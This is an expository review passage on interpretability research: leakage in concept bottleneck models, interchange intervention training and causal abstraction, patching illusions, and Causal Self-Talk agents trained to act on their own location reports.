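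Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a bone spur, and 40 of those 50 also have a narrowed joint. Arthritis is severe exactly when a patient has both. The model has one concept unit, "bone spur", and a person reading it takes any score above 0.5 to mean that a spur is present. Network A gives a score of 0.1 for no spur, 0.8 for a spur alone and 0.9 for a spur with a narrowed joint. Its head predicts "severe" when the score is above 0.85. The network identifies every spur and grades every patient correctly, but it relies on leakage, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 encodes whether the joint is narrowed, which the unit's label does not mention.

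The concept loss only weakly discourages such a code. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is −ln(score) when the concept is present, so a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11. Joint training favors the lower score whenever it reduces the loss on the answer by more than λ times the difference.

Network B uses the opposite code, with 0.8 for a spur with a narrowed joint and 0.9 for a spur alone. Its head predicts "severe" when the value is between 0.5 and 0.85. It also classifies every spur and every patient correctly.

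### Two measures of leakage

One measure compares the model with the best predictor that sees only the true concepts:

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_true, 0).

Kalampalikis and colleagues use this formula, adapted from Marconato and others (2023). In the example, the best rule based on the true concept predicts "severe" for every patient with a spur, and it is right for 90 of the 100 patients. Both networks score 100%, so Λ is 10 percentage points for each.

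The other measure is how much accuracy the model loses when somebody corrects all its concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it as

S_int = ACC_ref − ACC_corrected.

ACC_corrected is the accuracy of the model's own head when every concept unit holds its true value. ACC_ref is the accuracy of the same kind of head trained separately on true concepts, used to account for the limits of the head and the concept list. In the example, a correction sets the unit to 1 for patients with a spur and 0 for those without. Network A then classifies every patient with a spur as severe and is correct for 90 patients. Network B classifies no patients as severe, because 1 is above 0.85, and is correct for 60.

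| Network | Accuracy before correction | Best accuracy from true concept | Accuracy after correction | Λ | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 points | 0 |
| B | 100% | 90% | 60% | 10 points | 30 points |

If network B's head had used the unit only as a measure of bone spurs, it would have predicted as well from the true values as a head trained on them. Its poor response to those values shows that it relied on leaked information. Network A relies on leaked information just as much, but its code happens to agree with the corrected values for most patients, so it responds well to correction. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a poor response to correction as proof of leakage, but don't take a good response to rule it out.

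The proof assumes that the head works on the values a correction supplies. A head trained on scores around 0.7 might predict poorly when given an exact 1, even without leakage. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less with a linear head than with a small nonlinear one, although the two were about equally accurate before correction.

Λ has a different weakness. When the true concepts already determine the answer, as the bird attributes do, no model can predict it better than they do, so Λ is zero however much information leaks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure with the same limit, I(y; ĉ | c). This is the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y once the true concepts c are known, and it is 0.36 bits for both networks above. Parisini and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing,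 for each concept separately, how much the unit reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. The correlation of this score with S_int ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets.

### Leakage in trained models

Concept units can leak information even when they are not trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained units to detect handwritten fours and fives, using a dataset that contained neither. They then froze the units and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were absent from every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

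A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A digit that looks a little like a four therefore gets a different score from one that looks nothing like one, and the head can use this difference even under sequential training.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues built a task whose answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts and gave a jointly trained model concept units for only two of them. The model ranked cases almost perfectly (0.999, where 0.5 is chance), while a network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875. An extra unlabelled unit, meant to hold the third fact, did not reliably learn it or keep other information out of the labelled units.

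Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same excess in the knee X-rays. In models trained with a single concept each, predictors that used only the true concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, but the joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. The independent models' errors were close to those of the true-concept predictors. Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept unit. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird, and the "leg colour" unit did not respond to the leg. This evidence is weaker because the researchers suspected that the mapping methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

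Later tests found real networks that behaved like A and B. Kalampalikis and colleagues used small pictures of clothing with eight concepts, such as "tops", that could not distinguish all the classes. The true concepts allowed 60.0% accuracy, but a standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%. When they corrected its concepts, accuracy fell to about 60%, so S_int was close to zero despite a Λ of 31 points. Parisini and colleagues compared two models, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both scored perfectly on the usual measures, concept and answer accuracy, but S_int was zero for the first and 67 points for the second.

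### Removing the extra information

The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. In the example, 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, which removes the code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer. Models with unrounded scores were still highly accurate, but rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%, as expected.

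Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about a concept. To keep some of that uncertainty, the same paper ran the model repeatedly with random units switched off and averaged the rounded predictions. Accuracy on the uninformative concepts stayed near chance. Rounding still leaves a concern, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units can together carry a good deal of information about an image.

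Another remedy is to restrict which concepts the head can use for each class. Kalampalikis and colleagues connected each type of clothing only to the concepts relevant to it. This lowered the accuracy of one version of their model from 90.3% to 57.4%, just under the 60% achievable from the true concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the original design had no bottleneck. Its loss requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept, but doesn't prevent the unit from containing other information too. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. They add a penalty that pulls the unit towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. They also add random noise to the unit, so that small differences, such as between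 0.8 and 0.9, become hard to read.

The strongest penalty removed all measurable information about factors missing from the concept list when the task was to name an object's shape in artificial pictures. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, which shows that little of the original accuracy came from the named concepts. The penalty did much less on CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs. The standard model's units removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the missing attributes, beyond what the true concepts explained, and the strongest penalty reduced this only to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied data.

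### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) starts from these accuracy losses. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should let through the information the list leaves out and control where it goes.

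The paper calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions. First, the model must keep all the information about the answer that the image contains and the named concepts lack. Second, what a concept contributes to the answer must sit in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for wrong answers after all concepts have been set to their true values:

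L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with every concept set to c), y).

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled units. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that without the extra loss, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

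The paper compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species to see whether the head used the concepts sensibly. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model, about as many as two independent models shared with each other (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This is strong evidence that a model can leak and still use its concepts. But the 500 unlabelled units bypass those concepts, which therefore no longer account for the whole answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage gives only a partial explanation. Its concepts do explain only part of why a bird belongs to its species, but they account for all of the model's answer, because a strict bottleneck computes the answer from the concept values alone. There is good reason to prefer the leaky model for accurate predictions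 that experts can improve, but not for reconstructing the model's decision from its stated concepts.

Concept embeddings are another compromise. For each concept, the model produces one list of numbers, c⁺, for "present" and another, c⁻, for "absent". If the concept's score is p, the head receives p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, and a correction sets p to 1 or 0. Both lists depend on the image, so they can carry other information that remains after a correction. Parisini and colleagues therefore do not use the response to correction to measure leakage in these models. Almudévar and colleagues found that embeddings kept clearly more information beyond the named concepts than ordinary concept units did on two of five datasets.

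### When partial corrections do harm

Experts given a long list of concepts usually correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that this can make the answer worse, even in models trained with L_int. They also proved that the conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm. Correcting the concepts can increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely.

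A correction can fail because it changes the concept units but not the unlabelled ones. For example, an unlabelled unit might be active when the "bone spur" unit is probably wrong, and the head might have learned to reverse the bone spur value whenever that unit is active. If an expert corrects the bone spur value, the unlabelled unit stays active and the head reverses the correct value.

Verghese and colleagues tested bird classifiers with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. After training with L_int, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a loss that penalises the model whenever one more correction increases the error reduced this figure to 51.4% and hardly changed accuracy. These percentages count even tiny increases. The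 average worst increase was already small, and the added loss reduced it from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on their measure of error. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task needed.

The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead updates its unlabelled units when someone corrects a concept. It learns how the units vary together and uses this to predict how far to shift the unlabelled ones. With one concept unit and one unlabelled unit, the shift is the size of the correction times the covariance of the two units, divided by the variance of the concept unit. If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept unit by 2 raises the expected value of the unlabelled unit by 1. Marcou and colleagues report that the model is more accurate than competing models when the concept list is incomplete,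 and that corrections remain effective. A person inspecting the model still cannot tell what the unlabelled units mean.

### Language models with concept layers

Incomplete lists are an even bigger problem for language models, because no list of concepts determines the next word. CB-LLM, a research system, passes a language model's activations through a layer of named concept units. The version that generates text also has unlabelled units, trained not to carry the named concepts. Steerling, a language model from Guide Labs, combines named concepts, concepts it learns without labels, and an unlabelled remainder.

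In the developers' tests, changing concept values by hand steered the text generated by both systems, which is evidence that the concepts causally influence it. These tests do not show how much the text depends on the unlabelled parts. To measure that, a researcher could hold the named concepts fixed, replace the unlabelled activations with those from another input, and record how much the text changes.

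## Interchange intervention training: teaching a network what a variable should change

A bottleneck forces the answer through named units, but it doesn't determine how the answer should change when a unit changes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which trains this directly. Each training step performs an interchange intervention and trains the network to give the answer that should follow from the swap. The method extends the swapped examples of the two-weight network and needs no bottleneck.

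### One swap, step by step

The designer first writes a small causal model of the task, a program that computes the answer through named intermediate variables. To add three numbers x, y and z, the program might compute S = x + y and then return S + z. The designer then assigns S to a chosen set of neurons, which are unrelated to S before training.

Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so putting the source's S into the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The training program then makes the same swap in the network. It runs the network on the source, copies the activations of the assigned neurons into the run on the base, and has the later layers compute an answer. The target is 12, although the ordinary answers are 6 for the base and 15 for the source.

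The loss adds up the errors over pairs of inputs:

L = Σ Loss(C(b, V ← V(s)), N(b, H ← H(s))).

Here b is the base, s the source, C the causal model, V its variable, N the network and H the assigned neurons. The arrow means "set to the value it takes on". Training on the error adjusts the layers after the assigned neurons, and the earlier layers through both the base and source runs. The network therefore learns to compute the variable and to use it.

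A single swap isn't enough to identify the variable. All four networks in this table add three numbers correctly, but their assigned neurons hold different quantities. The correct answer after either swap is 12.

| Assigned neuron holds | Later layers add | Ordinary answer for (1, 2, 3) | After a swap from (4, 5, 6) | After a swap from (4, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | z | 6 | 12 | 12 |
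| x | y + z | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | nothing | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| x + z | y | 6 | 12 | 6 |

In the second network, y bypasses the assigned neuron. In the third, the neuron also carries information about z. The fourth network passes the first swap by chance but fails the second. Training on many swaps penalises all three faults, but it doesn't determine how the neuron encodes S. A neuron that holds 2(x + y) works equally well if the later layers halve it, so reading S from the network still requires a probe. The next section describes a related method that trains an agent to act on variables it reports.

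Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and decides whether both are true. It answers correctly on all four possible inputs but gives the wrong answer after 6 of the 32 possible swaps, because each of its two neurons also carries a little of the other neuron's input. One training update on one swap corrected all six errors.

### What zero loss guarantees

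If the loss is zero, every term in the sum must be zero, because no term can be negative. The network therefore gives the causal model's answer for every base and source in the sum. When the sum includes pairs in which the base and source are the same input, the guarantee also covers the network's ordinary answers to those inputs, without a swap, since swapping between identical inputs changes nothing.

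A causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the two have matching effects in this way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this relation as a common language for research on the inner workings of networks.

The guarantee covers only the inputs, neurons and variable in the sum. It does not extend to new inputs or to activations that no input produces. It also doesn't cover swapping two variables at once, because Geiger and colleagues swapped one at a time. Nor does it establish that the causal model describes the world correctly.

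Large networks rarely reach zero loss, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy (swap accuracy for short), the percentage of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. Swap accuracy can reach 100% while the loss is still above zero, because the causal model's answer only has to be the network's top choice.

### Training a variable to be readable or to be used

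Geiger and colleagues compared their method with multi-task training. In their version, a linear classifier reads the variable from the assigned neurons, and its error trains both the classifier and the whole network. This training makes the variable readable but does not require later layers to use it.

The first comparison used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer, and the network must name the digit it points to. Digits 0 to 3 point to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. In the training images, certain digits never appear in certain positions. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appear in the top right. The test measures whether the network can handle them there. Geiger and colleagues assigned each digit's identity to the matching quarter of an early layer in an image network.

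| Training | Accuracy on test images | Swap accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |

Every method reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images. Making the digits readable did not improve test accuracy, but training on swaps nearly solved the test. Much of this success came from also copying activations between different positions, for example from the top left to the top right, which gave the later layers digits in places where the training images never had them. When Geiger and colleagues copied only between matching positions, test accuracy was 0.09%. Swapping digits in the images themselves supplies similar combinations and came within about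 three points of interchange intervention training.

The second task was to follow commands in a grid world, such as walking to a small red circle. The causal model's variables were the target's size, colour and shape, and its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. The tests used a colour-shape combination and a size-shape combination that were missing from training, targets in a new direction, and routes longer than any in training. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were correct at every step.

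| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Multi-task | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| Interchange intervention | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| Both | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

Multi-task training did slightly better than interchange intervention training on new colours and much worse on new sizes. Combining the two methods did best throughout, so making a variable readable seems to help when the network is also trained to use it. On longer routes, even the combined method had a swap accuracy of only 8.49%, so the network mostly did not use its distance variables as intended.

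The third task shows most clearly that a network can answer correctly without using the assigned variable. BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The variable was the relation between parts of the two sentences. For instance, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". After training on extra sentences made by exchanging these phrases, BERT gave nearly perfect answers but had very low swap accuracy. With interchange intervention training, it reached about 100% on both measures when Geiger and colleagues assigned the variable to layer 6 or later.

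### An application to blood glucose

Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used the method to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model was a simulator of glucose and insulin in the body. They built a network with 13 connected modules and assigned each to one of the simulator's variables, such as the glucose in the stomach or the insulin in the liver. They trained it on simulated patients and tested it on 30 other simulated patients.

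The average error 30 minutes after the meal was 12.0 mg/dL with interchange intervention training and 12.9 without it. After two hours, it was 19.0 with the training and 19.4 without it. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, and Esponera and Cinà did not test them for statistical significance. The results varied less from run to run with the training.

Swaps at most modules produced errors of only 1 to 2 mg/dL relative to the simulator. Nine of the twelve modules listed had the same average error at 30 minutes, 1.21 mg/dL, possibly because swapping them hardly changes the prediction in either the simulator or the network. If so, the low error is weak evidence that the network uses these modules.

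The study also shows how the method depends on its causal model. Esponera and Cinà had to delete feedback terms from the simulator because the method requires a model without loops. When they used the full simulator, the average error at two hours was 32.7 mg/dL with the training and 35.4 mg/dL without it. They note that the method would teach a network incorrect medical knowledge as readily as correct knowledge.

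### Mappings that do the work themselves

Geiger and colleagues assigned the variables to neurons before training. Researchers can instead learn the assignment in a network that has already been trained. A common method, distributed alignment search, tries to learn a rotation of the activations such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes the answer as the causal model predicts.

A rotation is a fairly simple mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

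- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The three-number sum shows why this is possible. Suppose a network adds x, y and z without ever computing x + y. Its activations still differ for every input, so a flexible mapping can recover x, y and z from them and output x + y as one coordinate. For the base input (1, 2, 3), that coordinate is 3, and we replace it with the source's value, 9. The mapping can then convert the result back into the activations for (1, 8, 3), and the network answers 12 by its usual method. The swap succeeds perfectly even though only the mapping computed x + y.

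Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, swap accuracy was perfect for models with random weights. In the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's own performance more closely.

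The choice of mapping also affects which layers a variable seems to be in. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer.

### Several explanations of one network

Simple mappings don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first input is true and the second false, or the second true and the first false.

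Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms against groups of neurons in the network. They found 159 assignments with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of hundreds of consistent interpretations per part. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

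These are toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a large one, but the result still limits what a perfect swap score can prove. Such a score shows that changing certain activations has certain effects, not that the network follows one algorithm and no other. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the network. A designer who wants a chosen variable to control behaviour cares mainly about the effects of changing it, but a claim about how the network reaches its answers needs more evidence.

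### When a patch creates its own route

Patching can also change an answer by a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not use h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so x reaches the output only through h₃.

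Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which excludes h₃. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). Their components along this direction differ, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried x. But the patch produces this output by activating h₂, which is normally inactive, based on a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output.

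Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names inside one of the model's MLP layers. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. By contrast, patching a direction in the main activations passed between layers flipped 74.8% of answers, and still flipped 63.1% after the same removal.

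In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The suspicious direction flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a 46.7% shift matters, because several components often contribute to one answer and three such shifts together would change it. Both points are reasonable, but a partial shift is weaker evidence than a correct swap.

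Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test would reject h₃, the unit that plainly carries x in the toy network. They calculate that h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect after the removal, but this assumes that the remaining direction is left shorter than length one. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the full effect returns. The full effect also returns for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden units would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Their evidence from GPT-2 is more persuasive because the test did distinguish two directions there.

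### Fixing the mapping and holding out swaps

One response to these problems is to restrict the mapping before looking at the results. Interchange intervention training does this by choosing whole neurons in advance, so no mapping can be fitted afterwards to make the swaps work. For networks trained in the ordinary way, researchers usually allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* compares Sutter and colleagues' theorem to an old philosophical objection, that almost any physical system counts as running almost any program if we may interpret its states freely. It notes that a rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm in a network that compared pairs of objects. It also notes that, as of 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to have a causal variable with a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues think linear mappings may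 be sensible when there is reason to expect linear variables, but they know of no general principle for deciding how complex a mapping should be.

The other reply is to test on swaps not used in training. Wu and colleagues recommend this for any learned direction, since a direction fitted to one pair of facts may not work for any other. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings did well on new sentences that reused names from training, but swap accuracy was low when all the test names were new. This is a good reason to doubt that those mappings had found a general variable.

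Interchange intervention training needs the same check. In the digit task, when Geiger and colleagues copied activations only between matching positions, swap accuracy was 99.47% on the training images and 16.88% on the test images. The network had learned to use the assigned variables almost perfectly, but only for the combinations of digits and positions in its training data.

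## Causal Self-Talk: an agent trained to act on its own reports

Interchange intervention training needs a causal model to supply the right answer after each swap, and such a model is hard to write for an agent that explores a building. Causal Self-Talk, a method developed by Roy and colleagues at DeepMind, doesn't need one. It trains an agent to report where it expects to find things and sometimes erases the agent's memory, so that the agent has to rely on its report.

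### The duck task

The agent moves around a simulated building with five rooms, each with walls of a different colour. It receives short texts and images from its own viewpoint. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has one of four tags: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. A trial starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". To learn a duck's tag, the agent has to enter its room and look straight at it. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right duck earns a reward. The agent then returns to the central room and receives a new instruction.

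An episode lasts 5,000 steps, with no fixed number of trials. Between trials, the simulation has a 10% chance of shuffling the ducks' tags. The agent does best if it remembers where it saw each tag and searches again when the tags have moved.

At every step, the agent also outputs a message. In the "one-hot" version, the message names a room for each of the four tags. In the language version, it is a sentence about the tag the agent has to find, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." Roy and colleagues trained the messages to match the true locations. The agent can't always know these, so the best it can learn is to assign probabilities to the possible locations based on what it has seen. It then draws its message at random from those probabilities. Suppose it found the gavagai in the red room on the last trial, and a shuffle makes every arrangement equally likely. The red room should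 then get a probability of 92.5%, which is the 90% chance of no shuffle plus a quarter of the remaining 10%.

### Why feeding the report back is not enough

Let m_t be the agent's memory at step t, x_t its observation and z_t its message. The simplest design is an ordinary decoder, which computes z_t from m_t and sends it nowhere. The agent updates its memory by a learned rule f:

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t).

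The agent's actions depend only on its memory, so editing the message cannot change them.

A re-routed decoder feeds the message back into the agent:

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t).

An edited message could now change what the agent does, but the agent has no reason to use a message that only repeats m_t. The message is also less precise than the memory. If the memory gives the red room a 70% probability and the blue room 30%, the message will name the blue room 30% of the time. An agent that relied on the message would sometimes go to the less likely room. The two-weight network had the same problem when its report was wrong 10% of the time.

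Causal Self-Talk keeps the message and replaces the memory with an earlier one. In the experiments, this was always m_0, the memory from the start of the episode:

m′ = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_0).

Suppose the agent has found the gavagai in the red room and reports this. After the reset, its memory no longer contains the location, but the message does. If the agent uses the message, it can go straight to the red room instead of searching again. Without resets, the agent's memory would already contain what the message reports, so it would have no need to learn what the messages mean.

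### Three training targets

Roy and colleagues compared three ways of training the agent to respond to a message after a reset:

- Reward (CST-RL): the agent's memory is really reset while it is acting, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains it to earn as much reward as possible.
- Memory reconstruction (CST-MR): the agent should rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset. The loss is ‖m′ − m_{t+1}‖², the squared difference between the two.
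- Policy distillation (CST-PD): the agent should act as it would have acted without the reset. The loss is Σ γ(Δt)·D_KL(π_{t+Δt} ‖ π′_{t+Δt}), summed over later steps. Here π is the agent's probability distribution over actions without the reset, and π′ is the distribution after it. D_KL measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are equal, and γ sets how much each later step counts.

In reward training, each step had a 3% chance of a reset, which gave about 150 resets per episode. The other two methods simulated resets on recorded episodes, so the agent never had to act with an erased memory. In policy distillation, each step had a 3% chance of starting a new block, and all steps up to the end of a block counted equally (γ = 1).

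The two methods that use recordings resemble interchange intervention training, except that the target comes from the agent's own memory or behaviour instead of a causal model written by the designer. The choice of target matters when the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent tends to visit the blue room first even after seeing the right duck in the red one. Policy distillation favours messages that reproduce this habit, while reward training favours messages that correct it. Roy and colleagues note that reward training may have worked well because true messages also helped the agent earn reward in this task, which won't always be the case. Policy distillation more directly trains the agent's reports to match its behaviour.

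### Agreement without influence

Roy and colleagues measured correlational faithfulness at moments when the agent was in the central room. The score was the probability that the agent's report gave to the room it visited next, whether or not the right duck was there. If the report gave the red room 80% and the blue room 20%, and the agent went to the blue room, the score was 0.2. For the language version, they compared how likely the agent was to produce each of the four possible sentences.

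This score can be low even when the report is accurate. An agent that has just started an episode should assign each outer room a probability of 25%, so it scores 0.25 wherever it goes.

To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers began each trial by giving the agent a message that named a randomly chosen room as the location of the required tag. The score was the probability that the agent visited this room next. An agent that ignored the message would go there about a quarter of the time.

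Roy and colleagues trained each design between five and ten times. All the agents earned similarly high rewards, and their reports matched their behaviour about equally well, but they differed clearly in how they responded to injected messages. The ordinary decoder could not respond to the messages, and the re-routed decoder scored only slightly above chance. With one-hot messages, all three forms of Causal Self-Talk scored substantially higher.

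The language messages had weaker effects overall. Reward training still worked best, and policy distillation had a moderate effect. Memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning of the task or failed to make it follow the messages. Roy and colleagues suggest a likely reason. A sentence covers only one of the four tags, while a one-hot message covers all of them, so after a reset an agent with a language message loses whatever it knew about the other three.

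Memory reconstruction also makes the agent recover more information than the task requires. The memory consists of 512 numbers, while a one-hot message that assigns one of four rooms to each of four tags can take only 256 values. The agent has to rebuild the rest of the memory from its next observation, even if that information has no effect on where the agent goes. Roy and colleagues suspect that the method may be unsuitable for agents with very large memories.

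### Guiding the agent with messages

An agent that follows false messages should also benefit from true ones. To test this, Roy and colleagues shuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agent's earlier observations useless, and injected a message with the correct locations. They compared the agent's reward with the reward it earned without messages, both when the tags moved on every trial and when they never moved. The agents trained with Causal Self-Talk used the messages to find the right duck, and reward training again gave the best results.

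Because the agent acts on its own reports, an operator can use them to control it as well as to understand it. An operator who knows where an object is can tell the agent in the same terms the agent uses to report its expectations. If the operator is mistaken, the agent will go to the wrong room.

### What the resets leave untested

The agents learned to follow a message when their memory contained nothing about the current locations. The tests used the same condition, because Roy and colleagues had to reset the memory to m_0 for an injected message to take effect. An agent could therefore pass the tests by learning to use the message after a reset and to use its memory otherwise. The language models that Wang and colleagues trained on swapped examples may have learned a similar split.

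The results thus show that the agent can act on its reports, but not that its reports drive its behaviour in an ordinary episode. Edits are also a limited check on a running agent, because the check erases the memory that may have been controlling its behaviour. A stronger test would leave the memory intact and give the agent a message that contradicts it. If the agent remembers that the gavagai is in the red room and the message says it is in the blue room, the agent's next move would show whether it follows its memory or the message.

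Resets to later points in the episode could train the agent for this conflict. Suppose the gavagai was in the red room at step 1,000 and a shuffle has since moved it to the blue room. At step 3,000, the agent's memory contains the new location, and its message reports the blue room. If the memory from step 1,000 replaces the current one, the agent has to rely on the message instead of its memory to find the gavagai. Roy and colleagues described this general version but did not test it. It would also provide far more training examples, because a 5,000-step episode contains about 12.5 million pairs of an earlier and a later step.

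Another drawback of resetting to the start is that the message must contain everything from the episode that affects what the agent should do next. Four locations are enough for the duck task, but no short message could replace the memory of an agent with a more complicated job. The agent would have to combine a partial message with what it already remembers, which these agents never had to learn to do.

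The simulator also supplied the true location of every tag, so labels for training the messages were plentiful. Roy and colleagues leave open how well the method works with few labels or in situations where nobody has trained the reports. The messages covered only locations. A full answer to why the agent went to the red room might also include its goals and plans, and the researchers think suitable training data could extend the method to these.

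MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* similarly proposes that changing a language model's description of itself should change its behaviour. It adds that training a model to behave consistently with its self-descriptions could make the model itself more regular and easier to interpret.

### Networks that predict their own activations

Training a network to report on its internal state can change that state even when nothing uses the report. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained image and text classifiers to predict some of their own activations as an extra task. The network's final layer produced both the answer and the predictions, and the loss was

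L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)·‖â − a‖².

Here L_c is the error on the main task, a is the list of n activations to be predicted and â is the prediction. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

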